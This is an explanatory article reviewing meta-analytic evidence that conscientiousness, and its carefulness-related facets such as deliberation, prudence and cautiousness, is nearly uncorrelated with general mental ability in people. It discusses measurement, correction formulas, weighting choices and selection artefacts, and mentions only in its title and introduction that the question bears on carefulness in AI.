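# Whether conscientiousness is independent of cognitive ability in people, and what that implies for carefulness in AI

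## What are conscientiousness and general mental ability, and how are they measured?

Conscientiousness is the broad personality trait of being organised, dutiful, hard-working, self-controlled and deliberate. General mental ability, also called general intelligence, is what diverse cognitive tests measure in common. In *Personality and Intelligence*, Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) pooled 214 samples with about 121,000 people and found almost no correlation between the two (−.02, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 means a perfect one). If very able people can be careless, might very capable AI systems be careless too, or does care come with competence? Before applying the human evidence to that question, we need to know what psychologists mean by each term, what their scores measure, and what kind of independence a correlation near zero implies.

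### The two constructs

Most personality psychologists sort traits into five broad groups, the Big Five: neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth group, honesty–humility, and defines some of the others differently. In both models, each broad trait contains narrower ones, called facets. Roberts and Hill, in *The sourdough model of conscientiousness*, describe conscientiousness as a spectrum that includes being self-controlled, responsible to others, hard-working, orderly and rule-abiding. A Brookings Institution primer, *Conscientiousness*, also presents it as a family of dispositions. Wilmot and Ones (2019), in *A century of research on conscientiousness at work*, call it the most potent noncognitive predictor of occupational performance.

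People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as a vocabulary test and a puzzle with rotated shapes. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described a general factor behind this pattern. This factor is called general mental ability and is usually written *g*. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, a book that pools a century of research on personality and ability, Stanek and Ones say that *g* accounts for about half of the variation that the tests in a broad battery share. They place more specific abilities beneath *g*, ranging from fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) to crystallised ability (acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary).

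Stanek and Ones adopt a definition of *g* that includes the ability to plan, and many accounts of conscientiousness also include planning, but the word means different things in the two cases. An intelligence test can show that a person is able to work out a good plan when given a problem, but whether that person habitually plans is a matter of personality.

### Agreeing with statements and getting answers right

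A conscientiousness score usually comes from a questionnaire. One common questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2), has 60 items that complete the stem "I am someone who…", and 12 of them measure conscientiousness. In *Change in five-factor model personality traits during the acute phase*, a study from the coronavirus pandemic, participants rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then reversed the scores on items that describe the opposite of the trait and took the mean. For example, a person who gives a 4 to liking things in order and a 2 to being disorganised scores 4 on both, because the 2 is reversed to a 4.

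Such a form has no correct answers. The score summarises how people see themselves. In *What do conscientious people do?*, Jackson, Wood and colleagues point out that typical trait measures combine behaviours, thoughts and feelings into a single number, and they built an alternative that covers only behaviours. Researchers can also ask a colleague, spouse or supervisor to rate the person on similar statements. This avoids self-flattery, but a rater sees only part of the person's life.

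Ability tests have an answer key, while conscientiousness is usually measured by asking people to describe themselves. *Self-Control Outdoes Fluid Reasoning in Explaining Vocational and Academic Performance* measured both traits in the same people, using 12 self-descriptions for conscientiousness and 65 problems for reasoning (20 verbal, 20 numerical, 25 figural). Asking people how clever they are would be a poor substitute for testing them, because self-rated and tested intelligence correlate at only about .33, according to a meta-analysis that Anglim and colleagues cite. Conscientiousness has no standard test with an answer key, so nearly everything known about its relation to ability comes from comparing self-descriptions with test scores.

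The two methods also measure people under different conditions. Ackerman (2018), in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, uses the psychologist Lee Cronbach's distinction between typical behaviour and maximal performance. Personality questionnaires cover what people usually do across many situations, most of which leave them free to act as they like. Ability tests put people under strong pressure, with a time limit, fixed rules and often a job or university place at stake, so nearly everyone tries hard and habits have little room to show. For example, an accountant may find every error in a selection test but never reread her own spreadsheets once she has the job.

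Ackerman suspects that this mismatch hides real relations between personality and intelligence, and he proposes three ways round it:

- Researchers could ask people what they are capable of, for instance whether they could read alone for a long stretch, in place of what they usually do.
- They could instruct people to behave in a highly conscientious way and observe whether they manage it.
- They could look for ability in ordinary settings, in emails, conversation or everyday problem-solving.

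These proposals are sensible for someone who wants to compare like with like. The mismatch is less of a problem for carefulness, because the practical worry about a surgeon is usually whether she counts the instruments every time, rather than whether she can count them. Comparing people's best performance with their usual behaviour is close to what we need to address that worry, provided that they describe their usual behaviour accurately.

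Some psychologists dispute that personality and cognitive ability are naturally separate domains. Colin DeYoung has proposed treating intelligence as part of the openness trait, and argues that measuring the two by different methods obscures their overlap. The Big Five Aspect Scales, which he helped develop, include self-ratings of intellect under openness. Most other inventories exclude such items. No similar proposal about conscientiousness has won much support, so the dispute matters less for that trait than for openness.

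### Which facets are about care

Carefulness, meaning thinking before acting, checking one's work and avoiding needless harm, is only one part of conscientiousness. The main inventories divide the trait differently, and some have no separate scale for care. The table shows the facets that Anglim and colleagues list for four inventories, grouped by content.

| Inventory | Care | Order | Effort | Duty and other |
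|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Personality Inventory | deliberation | order | achievement striving, self-discipline | dutifulness, competence |
| HEXACO Personality Inventory | prudence, and in part perfectionism | organization | diligence | |
| Big Five Aspect Scales | | orderliness | industriousness | |
| BFI-2 | | organization | productiveness | responsibility |

Deliberation in the NEO is the habit of thinking things through before acting. Prudence in HEXACO is similar but puts more weight on holding back impulses, and HEXACO perfectionism covers thoroughness and attention to detail, including checking one's work. The BFI-2 facets are less closely related to carefulness. *New wine in an old bottle?*, a study of the BFI-2, defines organization as a preference for order and structure, productiveness as work ethic, and responsibility as commitment to fulfilling duties. Someone who "can always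 be counted on" may well be careful, but a respondent could truthfully claim one trait without the other. None of the four inventories has a conscientiousness facet for avoiding needless harm, and concern for other people falls mostly under agreeableness.

Some researchers treat caution as a separate facet of conscientiousness. The Concise Conscientiousness Measure, for example, has seven facets, including caution, tidiness and industriousness. *More than a whistle*, a study of football referees, used only the four facets its researchers judged relevant to officiating. Caution was not one of them, so the study's results on conscientiousness include no direct measure of caution.

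A high score on effort doesn't guarantee a high score on care. Stanek and Ones list compound traits, which combine several simpler ones, and two of these pair high scores on some parts of conscientiousness with low scores on another. "Sales potential" combines high industriousness with low cautiousness, and "ambitious risk taking" combines assertiveness and a drive to achieve with low cautiousness. Someone who fits either description could score near the middle of the overall conscientiousness scale because the high and low scores offset each other. A correlation between ability and total conscientiousness is therefore weaker evidence about carefulness than a correlation between ability and deliberation or prudence.

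### Correlation and its corrections

To compute a correlation, written *r*, a researcher converts each person's two scores into distances from the group average, measured in standard deviations, multiplies the two distances, and averages the products over everyone. The correlation is positive when people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other. Stanek and Ones judge the size of correlations using the benchmarks of the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer, in which .05 is very small, .10 small, .20 medium and .30 large.

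If two scores follow a bell curve and correlate at .20, a person who is above average on one has a 56% chance of being above average on the other. The chance is 60% at a correlation of .30 and 50% at zero. In the data of Anglim and colleagues, the HEXACO facets of conscientiousness correlate with one another at .39 on average, which corresponds to a chance of about 63%. In the BFI-2, the average correlation is .61. The facets are therefore related, but not closely enough for one to substitute for another.

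Every score contains some random error. People misread items, guess, or answer differently on a bad day. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and psychologists estimate it from how consistently people answer related items, or from how well a second sitting agrees with the first. Random error adds spread to the scores without adding any shared pattern, so it pulls the observed correlation towards zero. If the errors on the two measures have nothing to do with each other, one can undo the damage by dividing:

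ρ = r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Here ρ is the corrected correlation, which estimates what a researcher would find with error-free measures. It is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Anglim and colleagues report average reliabilities of .85 for broad personality traits and .88 for general intelligence, so the divisor is about .865. Dividing their observed correlation of .17 between openness and intelligence by .865 gives .20, the corrected figure they publish. Dividing the −.02 for conscientiousness gives −.023. The correction enlarges every correlation by the same proportion, about 16% in this case, so it barely changes one that is close to zero. Random error alone could shrink a true correlation of −.10 to −.02 only if both measures had reliabilities of around .20, far lower than any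 in serious use.

The correction formula does not remove systematic distortions, such as most people describing themselves as tidier than they are, or a study including only people whom an employer has already selected (range restriction).

A single study's result also depends on who happened to take part. With 100 participants and a true correlation of zero, chance alone will regularly produce values anywhere between −.20 and .20, which is enough for researchers to confidently report a positive or a negative relationship. Meta-analysts deal with this by averaging correlations from many studies, giving more weight to the larger and more precise studies. Stanek and Ones used this method on 60,690 correlations from about two million people. More than 40% of the correlations came from raw datasets that were already public.

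Meta-analysts report two kinds of range around an average correlation, which readers often confuse. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average itself. A credibility interval is the range in which most of the true correlations should lie across different settings, tests and populations. For example, openness has an average observed correlation with intelligence of .17, and the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from .15 to .18, because the average is based on more than 200 samples. But Anglim and colleagues also estimate that the underlying correlations vary from study to study with a standard deviation of .10. An 80% credibility interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, so here it would run from about .04 to .30. A new study could therefore find a correlation near zero, or a large one, without being wrong. Likewise, an average near zero can include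 settings where the relation is modestly positive and others where it is modestly negative.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Writers who call conscientiousness and ability independent may have any of three claims in mind.

One meaning of independence is that conscientiousness and general mental ability are uncorrelated in a given population, so people who score high on ability are, on average, as conscientious as everyone else. Meta-analyses of correlations test this directly.

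Another is that each trait helps to predict some outcome, such as job performance, when the other is held fixed. Personnel psychologists call this gain in prediction incremental validity, and it does not require the traits to be uncorrelated. Suppose two predictors correlate at .50 with each other and each correlates at .40 with performance. In a regression on both, each has a weight of (.40 − .50 × .40) / (1 − .50²), or about .27. If they were uncorrelated, each weight would be .40. Uncorrelated predictors are therefore more efficient as a pair, but a trait that is uncorrelated with ability, as eye colour may be, can still be useless for predicting performance.

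The remaining claim is that different processes cause the two traits. A correlation of zero does not establish this, because opposing influences can cancel. Anglim and colleagues review theories that propose both a positive and a negative influence. In Cattell's investment theory, effort put into learning builds knowledge, so conscientious people, who study harder, should score somewhat higher on tests of acquired ability. In the compensation account, less able people rely on self-discipline and deliberation to keep up, which would make them more conscientious. If the first process alone would produce a correlation of .10 and the second −.10, a researcher would observe roughly zero even though ability and conscientiousness were influencing each other.

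Effects that only roughly cancel could leave a correlation of −.02. This is much more plausible than perfect cancellation, which would be a coincidence and has never been shown. A correlation across people compares different individuals at one moment, so it doesn't show what would happen to one person's carefulness if her ability rose. The causal claim needs other evidence, from twin studies, studies that follow the same people over many years, or interventions that raise one trait and measure the other.

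## How strongly are the two correlated?

Early psychologists expected able people to have better characters too. Edward Thorndike wrote that "superiority in one desirable trait implies superiority in any other", but Ackerman points out that he presented no data. Irving Lorge's 1940 review of roughly 200 correlations between intelligence and personality scales of every kind gave the idea little support. The correlations ranged from −.49 to .79, with a median of .04, and half were between −.15 and .15. Some of the samples were clinical, which may account for the largest values. Lorge worked decades before the Big Five, so we can't treat his median as an estimate for conscientiousness in particular.

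In 1997, Ackerman and Heggestad pooled 135 studies of non-clinical adolescents and adults to estimate the correlations between 19 personality traits and 10 abilities. About half of the trait-ability pairs with enough data had an average correlation that differed reliably from zero, but few averages exceeded .20. According to Anglim and colleagues, the 1997 correlations of general intelligence with agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness each came from only three to six studies. Averages from so few studies can be very inaccurate. For example, the 1997 correlation for openness was .33, based on three studies, and it fell to between .20 and .23 when later researchers had more than 200.

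Judge and colleagues (2007) needed the correlation for a study of job performance and self-efficacy, which is people's confidence in what they can do. They had between 38 and 61 samples for each of the Big Five, and estimated the correlation between conscientiousness and general mental ability at −.04 after correcting for measurement error. Poropat (2009), whose main subject was academic performance, obtained −.03, according to Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "conscientiousness"?*

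Three further meta-analyses appeared in 2022 and 2023. Anglim and colleagues found an average correlation of −.02. Stanek and Ones (2023) report .01 in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, an appendix to their book. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* (2023), which covers 81 studies, gives .02.

| Meta-analysis | Samples or studies | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and colleagues, 2007 | 38 to 61 | 11,190 to 21,602 | −.04 (corrected) |
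| Poropat, 2009 | | | −.03 |
| Anglim and colleagues | 214 | 120,885 | −.02 (observed) |
| Stanek and Ones | 369 | 345,165 | .01 (observed and corrected) |
| *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* | 81 | | .02 |

All five estimates lie between −.04 and .02, so they differ in sign but are all close to zero. The two largest analyses are also precise. Anglim and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −.03 to .00, and Stanek and Ones report a 90% interval of .00 to .02. An average correlation of even .10 would be hard to reconcile with either interval.

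Erceg and colleagues' new data fit this pattern. They asked 477 people to rate statements such as "I keep things organized" and found a correlation of −.04 between IQ and conscientiousness. The statement most closely related to IQ correlated with it at −.18. In a sample of that size, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about .09 in either direction, so the study adds a little support to the larger ones but could not have overturned them.

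### How the two largest meta-analyses differ

Anglim and colleagues combined only questionnaires that measure the same thing in the same way. They accepted official versions of four inventories (the NEO, the Big Five Aspect Scales, the BFI-2 and the HEXACO) and required an objective test broad enough to represent general intelligence. They searched two databases in April 2021 and read 859 articles in full. Of these, 193 reported a relevant correlation, and another 198 had measured both traits without reporting how they were related. The researchers asked the authors in both groups for raw data or full tables of correlations, which matters because a correlation near zero is easy to leave out of an article. They also adjusted the averages for studies that might have been missing, which made no material difference.

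Stanek and Ones use a much wider range of research. Their *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database* holds correlations from research done between 1925 and 2013, so it includes many inventories older than the Big Five. They placed each scale in a hierarchy of traits. Conscientiousness is at the top of its branch, with two "aspects" below it, industriousness and orderliness. Below these are six facets: achievement, cautiousness, dependability, order, persistence and procrastination avoidance. Grouping scales this way lets them use far more data, but scales that share a label may not measure quite the same trait. Anglim and colleagues criticize Stanek's 2014 doctoral thesis for this kind of grouping, which combined scales from a very diverse set of questionnaires.

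The two projects probably share some older studies, so they aren't fully independent. But more than half of the people in Anglim and colleagues' full dataset come from studies dated 2015 or later, after the other database ends. The two teams used different rules and largely different participants, yet their estimates are within .03 of each other.

They also agree on how much the correlation varies between settings. Stanek and Ones give an 80% credibility interval of −.11 to .13. Anglim and colleagues estimate that the underlying correlations have a standard deviation of .08, which implies an interval of about −.12 to .08. The average also varies slightly by inventory. It is .00 with the HEXACO, −.02 with the NEO, −.03 with the BFI-2 and −.06 with the Big Five Aspect Scales, though the BFI-2 and Aspect Scales figures come from only 4 and 13 samples, respectively.

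### What a correlation near zero means for the ablest tenth

Suppose 1,000 people take an ability test and a perfectly accurate measure of conscientiousness, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The 100 people with the highest ability scores would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on that test. Multiplying 1.75 by the correlation gives their expected average in conscientiousness, also in standard deviations from the mean.

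If the correlation is zero, their average conscientiousness is the same as everyone else's, and 50 of the 100 are below average. If it is .30, they average about .53 standard deviations above the mean. Individuals still vary almost as much as people in general, with a standard deviation of √(1 − .30²), or about .95, so about 29 of the 100 would be below average. The table gives the result for other correlations.

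| Correlation with ability | Share of the ablest tenth who are below average in the trait |
|---|---|
| −.10 | 57% |
| −.02 | 51% |
| .00 | 50% |
| .10 | 43% |
| .20 | 36% |
| .30 | 29% |

The estimates of the two largest meta-analyses imply that 51% or 49% of the most able tenth of people are below average in conscientiousness. Even at the ends of the credibility interval that Stanek and Ones report, the share would be 41% or 58%. By the same calculation, about half of the most conscientious tenth are below average in ability.

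The example assumes that any relation follows a straight line. A correlation of zero could also arise if conscientiousness rose with ability up to a point and then fell. Ackerman warns that meta-analyses are poorly suited to finding such curves. Anglim and colleagues looked for them in a subset of their data and found minimal evidence of curved relationships between personality and intelligence.

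Unlike conscientiousness, openness to experience correlates with general intelligence on the same questionnaires and tests. The corrected correlation is .20 in Anglim and colleagues and .26 in Stanek and Ones, so 32% to 36% of the most intelligent tenth of people would be less open than average. The relation is strongest for facets about intellectual interests, such as the NEO's openness to ideas (.25 before correction). Neuroticism has a weaker, negative correlation, at −.08 in Anglim and colleagues and −.07 in Stanek and Ones before correction. Self-descriptions can therefore correlate with test scores when the traits overlap, so a general failure of questionnaires would not explain the near-zero correlation for conscientiousness.

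### The facets closest to carefulness

Carefulness could correlate with cognitive ability even if conscientiousness as a whole does not, because other facets could correlate in the opposite direction and cancel it out. The table gives the results for the facets closest to carefulness, including cautiousness from Stanek and Ones's hierarchy.

| Facet | Samples | People | Correlation with general mental ability |
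|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation (NEO), Anglim and colleagues | 31 | 32,487 | −.01 |
| Prudence (HEXACO), Anglim and colleagues | 11 | 29,659 | .05 |
| Perfectionism (HEXACO), Anglim and colleagues | 11 | 29,659 | .04 |
| Cautiousness, Stanek and Ones | 72 | 380,929 | −.08 (corrected) |

The average correlation between deliberation and cognitive ability is indistinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval of −.04 to .02. Prudence has a small positive correlation with ability, with an interval of .02 to .09. If that correlation is .05, between 46% and 47% of the most able tenth of people would be less prudent than average, so hiring on ability alone would do little to select for prudence. The interval for perfectionism includes zero. Erceg and colleagues found a correlation of −.07, but their questionnaire statements were about refusing to stop until everything is perfect, and their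 sample was too small to distinguish −.07 from zero.

Most of the HEXACO data come from job applicants. One sample of 20,939 applicants in Australia accounts for 71% of the people in the prudence and perfectionism estimates. Applicants have reason to present themselves as careful, and those with higher cognitive ability may be better at it, so the .05 correlation for prudence calls for some caution.

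Cautiousness is the only facet in the table with a negative correlation larger than .01. Stanek and Ones suggest in *Of Anchors & Sails* that people who take chances may learn more, or that people who find reasoning hard may become cautious to cope. Before choosing between these explanations, we need to know whether the correlation is typical of the studies that went into it.

### How one sample can change the average

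In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones (2023) repeated their calculations without Project Talent, the largest study in their database and one they describe as representative. The difference in sample sizes shows that Project Talent contributed about 354,500 people to the averages for cautiousness, industriousness and order. All three averages changed considerably without it.

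| Trait | Project Talent's share of people | Corrected correlation with it (80% credibility interval) | Corrected correlation without it (80% credibility interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautiousness | 93% | −.08 (−.12 to −.03) | .03 (−.09 to .15) |
| Industriousness | 92% | .32 (.23 to .42) | .13 (−.11 to .36) |
| Order | 91% | .17 (.08 to .25) | −.03 (−.13 to .07) |
| Conscientiousness (broad trait) | 0% | .01 (−.11 to .13) | .01 (−.11 to .13) |

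One sample can do this because Stanek and Ones weight each study by its number of participants. For cautiousness, Project Talent gets 93% of the weight, so the 71 other samples, with 26,382 people in total, have almost no influence on the result. Their average observed correlation is .02. Calculating backwards from the published averages gives an observed correlation of about −.07 for Project Talent. The combined average is .93 × (−.07) + .07 × .02, which is about −.06, or −.08 after correction.

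Anglim and colleagues use a random-effects model, which limits the weight of very large samples. Each sample's weight is 1 / (variance due to chance + variance between studies). A very large sample has almost no variance due to chance, but the variance between studies still limits its weight. Suppose the true correlations vary between studies with a standard deviation of .08, which is a variance of .0064. Project Talent would then have a weight of about 156, and a sample of 372 people, the average size of the other 71 samples, would have a weight of about 110. Project Talent would supply about 2% of the total weight instead of 93%, and the observed average would be .02. For the same reason, the large sample of Australian applicants supplies only about an eighth of the weight for prudence, although it has 71% of the people.

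Both ways of weighting are legitimate, but for different purposes. Weighting by participants is reasonable if every study is estimating the same correlation, because the largest study then has the best estimate. If the correlation differs between populations and questionnaires, even a perfect measurement from one study can't replace measurements from the others. The credibility intervals without Project Talent are wide, so the correlations do seem to differ. The figures without it are therefore the better guide to what a typical study finds.

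The dominance of one sample also makes the intervals misleading. Project Talent has 92% of the weight in the estimate for industriousness and ability, so the credibility interval mostly reflects that sample rather than how much the relation varies across samples. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones call the relation robust because the lower end of this interval is .23. Without Project Talent, the interval runs from −.11 to .36, so the relation may well be absent or slightly negative in some settings.

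Project Talent also strengthened the correlations between ability and traits unrelated to effort or care. Without it, the correlation with compassion drops from .26 to −.01, and the correlation with being uneven-tempered shrinks from −.29 to −.08. In that sample, abler people evidently described themselves as kinder, calmer and harder-working. They may really have been so, or the pattern may reflect the particular questionnaires or a tendency of abler participants to describe themselves favourably. Whatever the reason, the pattern weakens the case for a special link between ability and industriousness.

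Other measures of effort do not suggest a strong link. Anglim and colleagues found observed correlations with cognitive ability of −.06 for industriousness in the Big Five Aspect Scales, −.06 for productiveness in the BFI-2, −.02 for achievement striving in the NEO and .02 for diligence in the HEXACO. Erceg and colleagues also found −.06 for industriousness. Stanek and Ones themselves report a corrected correlation of .04 for achievement, an estimate that Project Talent did not affect.

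The main result, a correlation of .01 for broad conscientiousness, doesn't depend on whether Project Talent is included. It is based on 345,165 participants, fewer than Project Talent alone had, and the figures are identical with and without that study.

### Order and dependability

A liking for order is the most consistent exception among the facets, with a slightly negative correlation with ability. Anglim and colleagues report −.04 for order in the NEO and −.07 for the corresponding scales in the HEXACO, the Big Five Aspect Scales and the BFI-2, though the BFI-2 figure rests on four samples and could be due to chance. Among individual questionnaire statements, those about cleaning and keeping things tidy had some of the stronger negative correlations with intelligence. Stanek and Ones find −.06 for their orderliness aspect, and −.03 for the narrower facet of order once they leave out Project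 Talent. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* reports that order and achievement striving were the only facets with a statistically significant relation to ability.

The effect is small. With a correlation of −.07, about 55% of the most able tenth of people would be less orderly than average. Some researchers propose that less able people may rely more on structure and routine. A tidy desk is also poor evidence of carefulness, since a person can keep one and still send out unchecked work.

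Dependability, the tendency to be responsible and dutiful, is an exception in the other direction. Stanek and Ones estimate its corrected correlation with general mental ability at .16, based on 81 samples with 31,994 people, none of them from Project Talent. If this is right, about 39% of the most able tenth of people are less dependable than average, and able people would have a modest advantage on a trait that employers value.

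But this result varies more than any other in the conscientiousness family. Its credibility interval runs from −.08 to .40, which suggests that the scales under this label differ considerably, or that the correlation depends heavily on who is taking part. The nearest equivalents in the standard inventories have much weaker correlations, at −.01 for dutifulness in the NEO (30 samples) and .05 for responsibility in the BFI-2 (four samples). Stanek and Ones also find that dependability is more closely related to what people have learned than to how well they reason, with corrected correlations of .24 for verbal ability and −.07 for fluid ability. One plausible reason is that dependable students learn more at school.

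The NEO facet of competence also has a small positive correlation with cognitive ability (.05). Anglim and colleagues attribute this to the facet's wording, because some of its statements are about how much people have achieved in areas where ability helps. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that able people are more conscientious.

### The disagreement over fluid ability

The two largest meta-analyses differ most on fluid ability, which is reasoning about new problems. Stanek and Ones report a corrected correlation of −.14 with conscientiousness, from 105 samples and 81,840 people. Anglim and colleagues found −.01, from 62 samples and 35,790 people. *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities* reports −.06. It also reports −.06 for crystallised ability but .02 overall, presumably because the three averages come from different sets of studies.

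Correction for measurement error cannot explain the gap, since the observed correlation in Stanek and Ones is already −.11. The choice of studies is a more likely reason. For this comparison, Anglim and colleagues used only studies that had measured both fluid and crystallised ability in the same people, while Stanek and Ones included any study with a suitable test. Anglim and colleagues found correlations of −.01 for fluid and −.02 for crystallised ability.

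Stanek and Ones' data on fluid ability may also be less varied than the number of samples suggests. Compassion, assertiveness, tolerance and risk taking have little in common, yet the average for each comes from 39 to 43 samples totaling 41,000 to 42,000 people. This suggests that one block of about 40 related samples supplies most of the data on several traits. If the data on the facet of order, which come from 50 samples and 43,299 people, include the same block, it would account for nearly all of that result too. The correlation between order and fluid ability is −.32 in Stanek and Ones, but only −.02 in the NEO data of Anglim and colleagues.

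Stanek and Ones also report weaker correlations between conscientiousness and narrower reasoning tests. The corrected correlation is −.05 for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples), averaged across 220 samples with 307,721 people. It is −.06 for sequential reasoning (working out step by step what follows from given premises). A slight negative correlation of around −.05 is therefore easier to defend than −.14.

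Carefulness follows a similar pattern, except that one negative result is harder to dismiss. Stanek and Ones find a corrected correlation of −.14 between cautiousness and sequential reasoning, from 38 samples with 12,720 people, none of them from Project Talent. Anglim and colleagues find a correlation of .02 between NEO deliberation and fluid ability, from 13 samples with 14,304 people. A correlation of −.14 implies that about 60% of people in the top tenth for sequential reasoning would be less cautious than average, while .02 implies that about 49% of those in the top tenth for fluid ability would be less deliberate than average.

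## Could the near-zero correlation be an artefact?

The tests and questionnaires are too reliable for random measurement error to shrink a substantial correlation to −.02. But any of three systematic distortions could produce a correlation near zero even if able people really are more careful. Most studies recruit students or employees, who were often selected for ability, diligence or both. Less able people may become more conscientious to keep up, which would offset any tendency for ability to make people careful. Or people may judge themselves against their classmates and colleagues, who tend to resemble them.

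### How selection can create or hide a correlation

Suppose a university admits people on the sum of their ability and their conscientiousness. Students with less ability needed more conscientiousness to get in, so the two are negatively correlated among students, even if they are unrelated in the population.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if both scores follow a bell curve. Call the two scores A and C, measured in standard deviations from the population average, and call their true correlation ρ. The sum A + C has a variance of 2(1 + ρ), the difference A − C has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), and the sum and the difference are independent of each other. Admitting the top half on the sum leaves the spread of the differences unchanged, but reduces the variance of the sum to a fraction k = 1 − 2/π, or about .363, of what it was. The correlation among the people admitted is then:

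r = [k(1 + ρ) − (1 − ρ)] / [k(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ)]

With a true correlation of 0, this gives (.363 − 1) / (.363 + 1), which is −.47. With a true correlation of .47, it gives 0, so a researcher who studied only these students could find no relation between two traits that are strongly related in everyone else. The table gives the results for other admission rates, each with its own value of k.

| Share admitted on the sum of the two traits | Correlation among those admitted if the true one is 0 | True correlation that would appear as 0 |
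|---|---|---|
| 90% | −.17 | .17 |
| 75% | −.30 | .30 |
| 50% | −.47 | .47 |
| 10% | −.71 | .71 |

Real selection is much looser than this. Exam results, interviews, family money and luck all affect who goes to university or gets a job, so the two traits account for only part of the outcome. Suppose each trait correlates at .30 with the admission criterion. Admitting the top half would turn a true correlation of 0 into −.06, and admitting only the top tenth would turn it into −.08. For a true correlation of .30 to disappear, each trait would have to correlate with the criterion at about .69 if half were admitted, or about .60 if a tenth were. Conscientiousness questionnaires don't predict success at school or work nearly that well.

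An employer who selects on ability alone distorts the correlation less, because this narrows the range of ability in the sample without creating a trade-off between ability and conscientiousness. If the employer takes the top half on ability, a true correlation of .20 shrinks to .12 and one of .30 shrinks to .19. This kind of selection can't make a positive correlation negative, and it leaves a correlation of zero unchanged.

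### Samples with less selection

If selection were hiding a positive correlation, that correlation should show up among people who haven't yet been selected. Nearly all children go to school, so samples of pupils should be less distorted than samples of students and employees. Anglim and colleagues found an average correlation of .03 in samples with a mean age under 18 (at least 20 samples and 14,179 people) and −.03 in samples with a mean age between 18 and 59 (at least 146 samples and 81,621 people). The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is in the direction selection would produce. Loose selection would also produce a gap of about this size. If the adults were the top half on something that correlated at .30 with both conscientiousness and cognitive ability, a true correlation of .03 would appear as −.03.

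The two groups also differ in age, which may explain the gap instead. Even if selection explains the whole gap, the correlation without selection would be about .03, and 48% of the most able tenth of people would still be less conscientious than average.

Murray, Johnson and colleagues (2014) tested the selection argument more directly in *How are conscientiousness and cognitive ability related to one another?* They suspected that some earlier studies had found negative correlations because the samples had been selected on a combination of the two traits. To imitate selection, they removed everyone below a certain level of performance from one sample of adolescents and one of adults, then compared the correlations before and after. Friedrich and Schütz (2025) report in *Changes in conscientiousness during adolescence* that most of the correlations were positive or indistinguishable from zero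 both times. Only the correlation between ability and achievement striving among people in the highest occupational category turned negative.

Murray and colleagues consider selection a likely source of the earlier negative results, while Friedrich and Schütz take the same analysis as evidence against it, because imitating selection rarely produced a negative correlation. Loose selection would shift correlations by only a few hundredths, so it could play a small role and still rarely produce a negative correlation. Neither interpretation suggests a large positive correlation before selection.

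A random sample of the whole population avoids selection by universities and employers. *The association between personality and cognitive ability* (Rammstedt, Danner and Martin, 2016) used one from Germany. Researchers drew adults aged 16 to 65 at random from local population registers and tested their literacy and numeracy in 2012. In 2014 they re-interviewed 3,758 of the original 5,465 with a short personality questionnaire. Conscientiousness correlated at −.09 with literacy and −.08 with numeracy, or −.12 and −.10 after correction for measurement error. The selection argument predicts a zero or positive correlation in such a sample, so this result counts against it.

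The study has weaknesses that could have produced a small negative correlation. It measured conscientiousness with only three statements, and nearly a third of the original participants did not take part in the second interview. It also did not adjust for age, and older adults tend to be more conscientious but do worse on reasoning tests. If age correlated at .20 with conscientiousness and at −.20 with the test scores, it would contribute −.04 to the correlation, about half of the observed value. Anglim and colleagues found that adjusting for age made no material difference in their data, but that analysis excluded most of their samples because the age ranges were too narrow.

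Friedrich and Schütz used another broad sample, 7,122 German pupils from every type of secondary school. The pupils took tests of reasoning and perceptual speed (matching symbols quickly) in the fifth and ninth grades, and rated their own conscientiousness at about ages 12–13, 14–15 and 18–19. Conscientiousness had correlations of −.11 to .00 with reasoning (average −.05) and −.02 to .07 with perceptual speed (average .02). The conscientiousness scale had only two items and a reliability of about .5, so measurement error matters more here than in the large meta-analyses. Correcting for it would change the strongest correlation, −.11, to about −.19.

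Project Talent, the large representative study that dominated some of Stanek and Ones's averages for facets, found that ability correlates positively with industriousness and order, two facets of conscientiousness. The German samples, which are also broad, instead suggest a slightly negative relation with conscientiousness as a whole. Since these negative results come from samples with little selection, selection alone is a poor explanation for the near-zero average.

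### Do less able people compensate?

Conscientious people put more effort into their education, which raises intelligence test scores, so Anglim and colleagues find the near-zero correlation theoretically interesting. One possible explanation is that less able people rely on diligence to keep up. Moutafi and colleagues proposed this compensation hypothesis in 2003 to explain why more able people seemed less orderly.

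Ability might make people more careful, while less able people take extra care to compensate. If these effects cancel out, more able people would be no more careful than others in practice, but they would be more careful than others if less able people were no longer under pressure to compensate.

Comparing the facets of conscientiousness is one way to test for compensation. Moutafi and colleagues expected compensation to work mainly through order, self-discipline and deliberation, so these facets should have the most negative correlations with ability. On the NEO, Anglim and colleagues found correlations with general intelligence of −.04 for both order and self-discipline, and −.01 for deliberation. The first two fit the hypothesis but are tiny. Deliberation, the facet closest to carefulness, shows no sign of compensation, though an equally strong opposing influence could be cancelling it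 out.

Compensation should be strongest where people have to meet someone else's standard, as they do at work. Rammstedt and colleagues found that conscientiousness and ability were negatively related among Germans in full-time work, but not among those who worked part-time or not at all. They interpret this as support for compensation, but also mention that people in less skilled occupations may simply be more conscientious than people in highly skilled ones.

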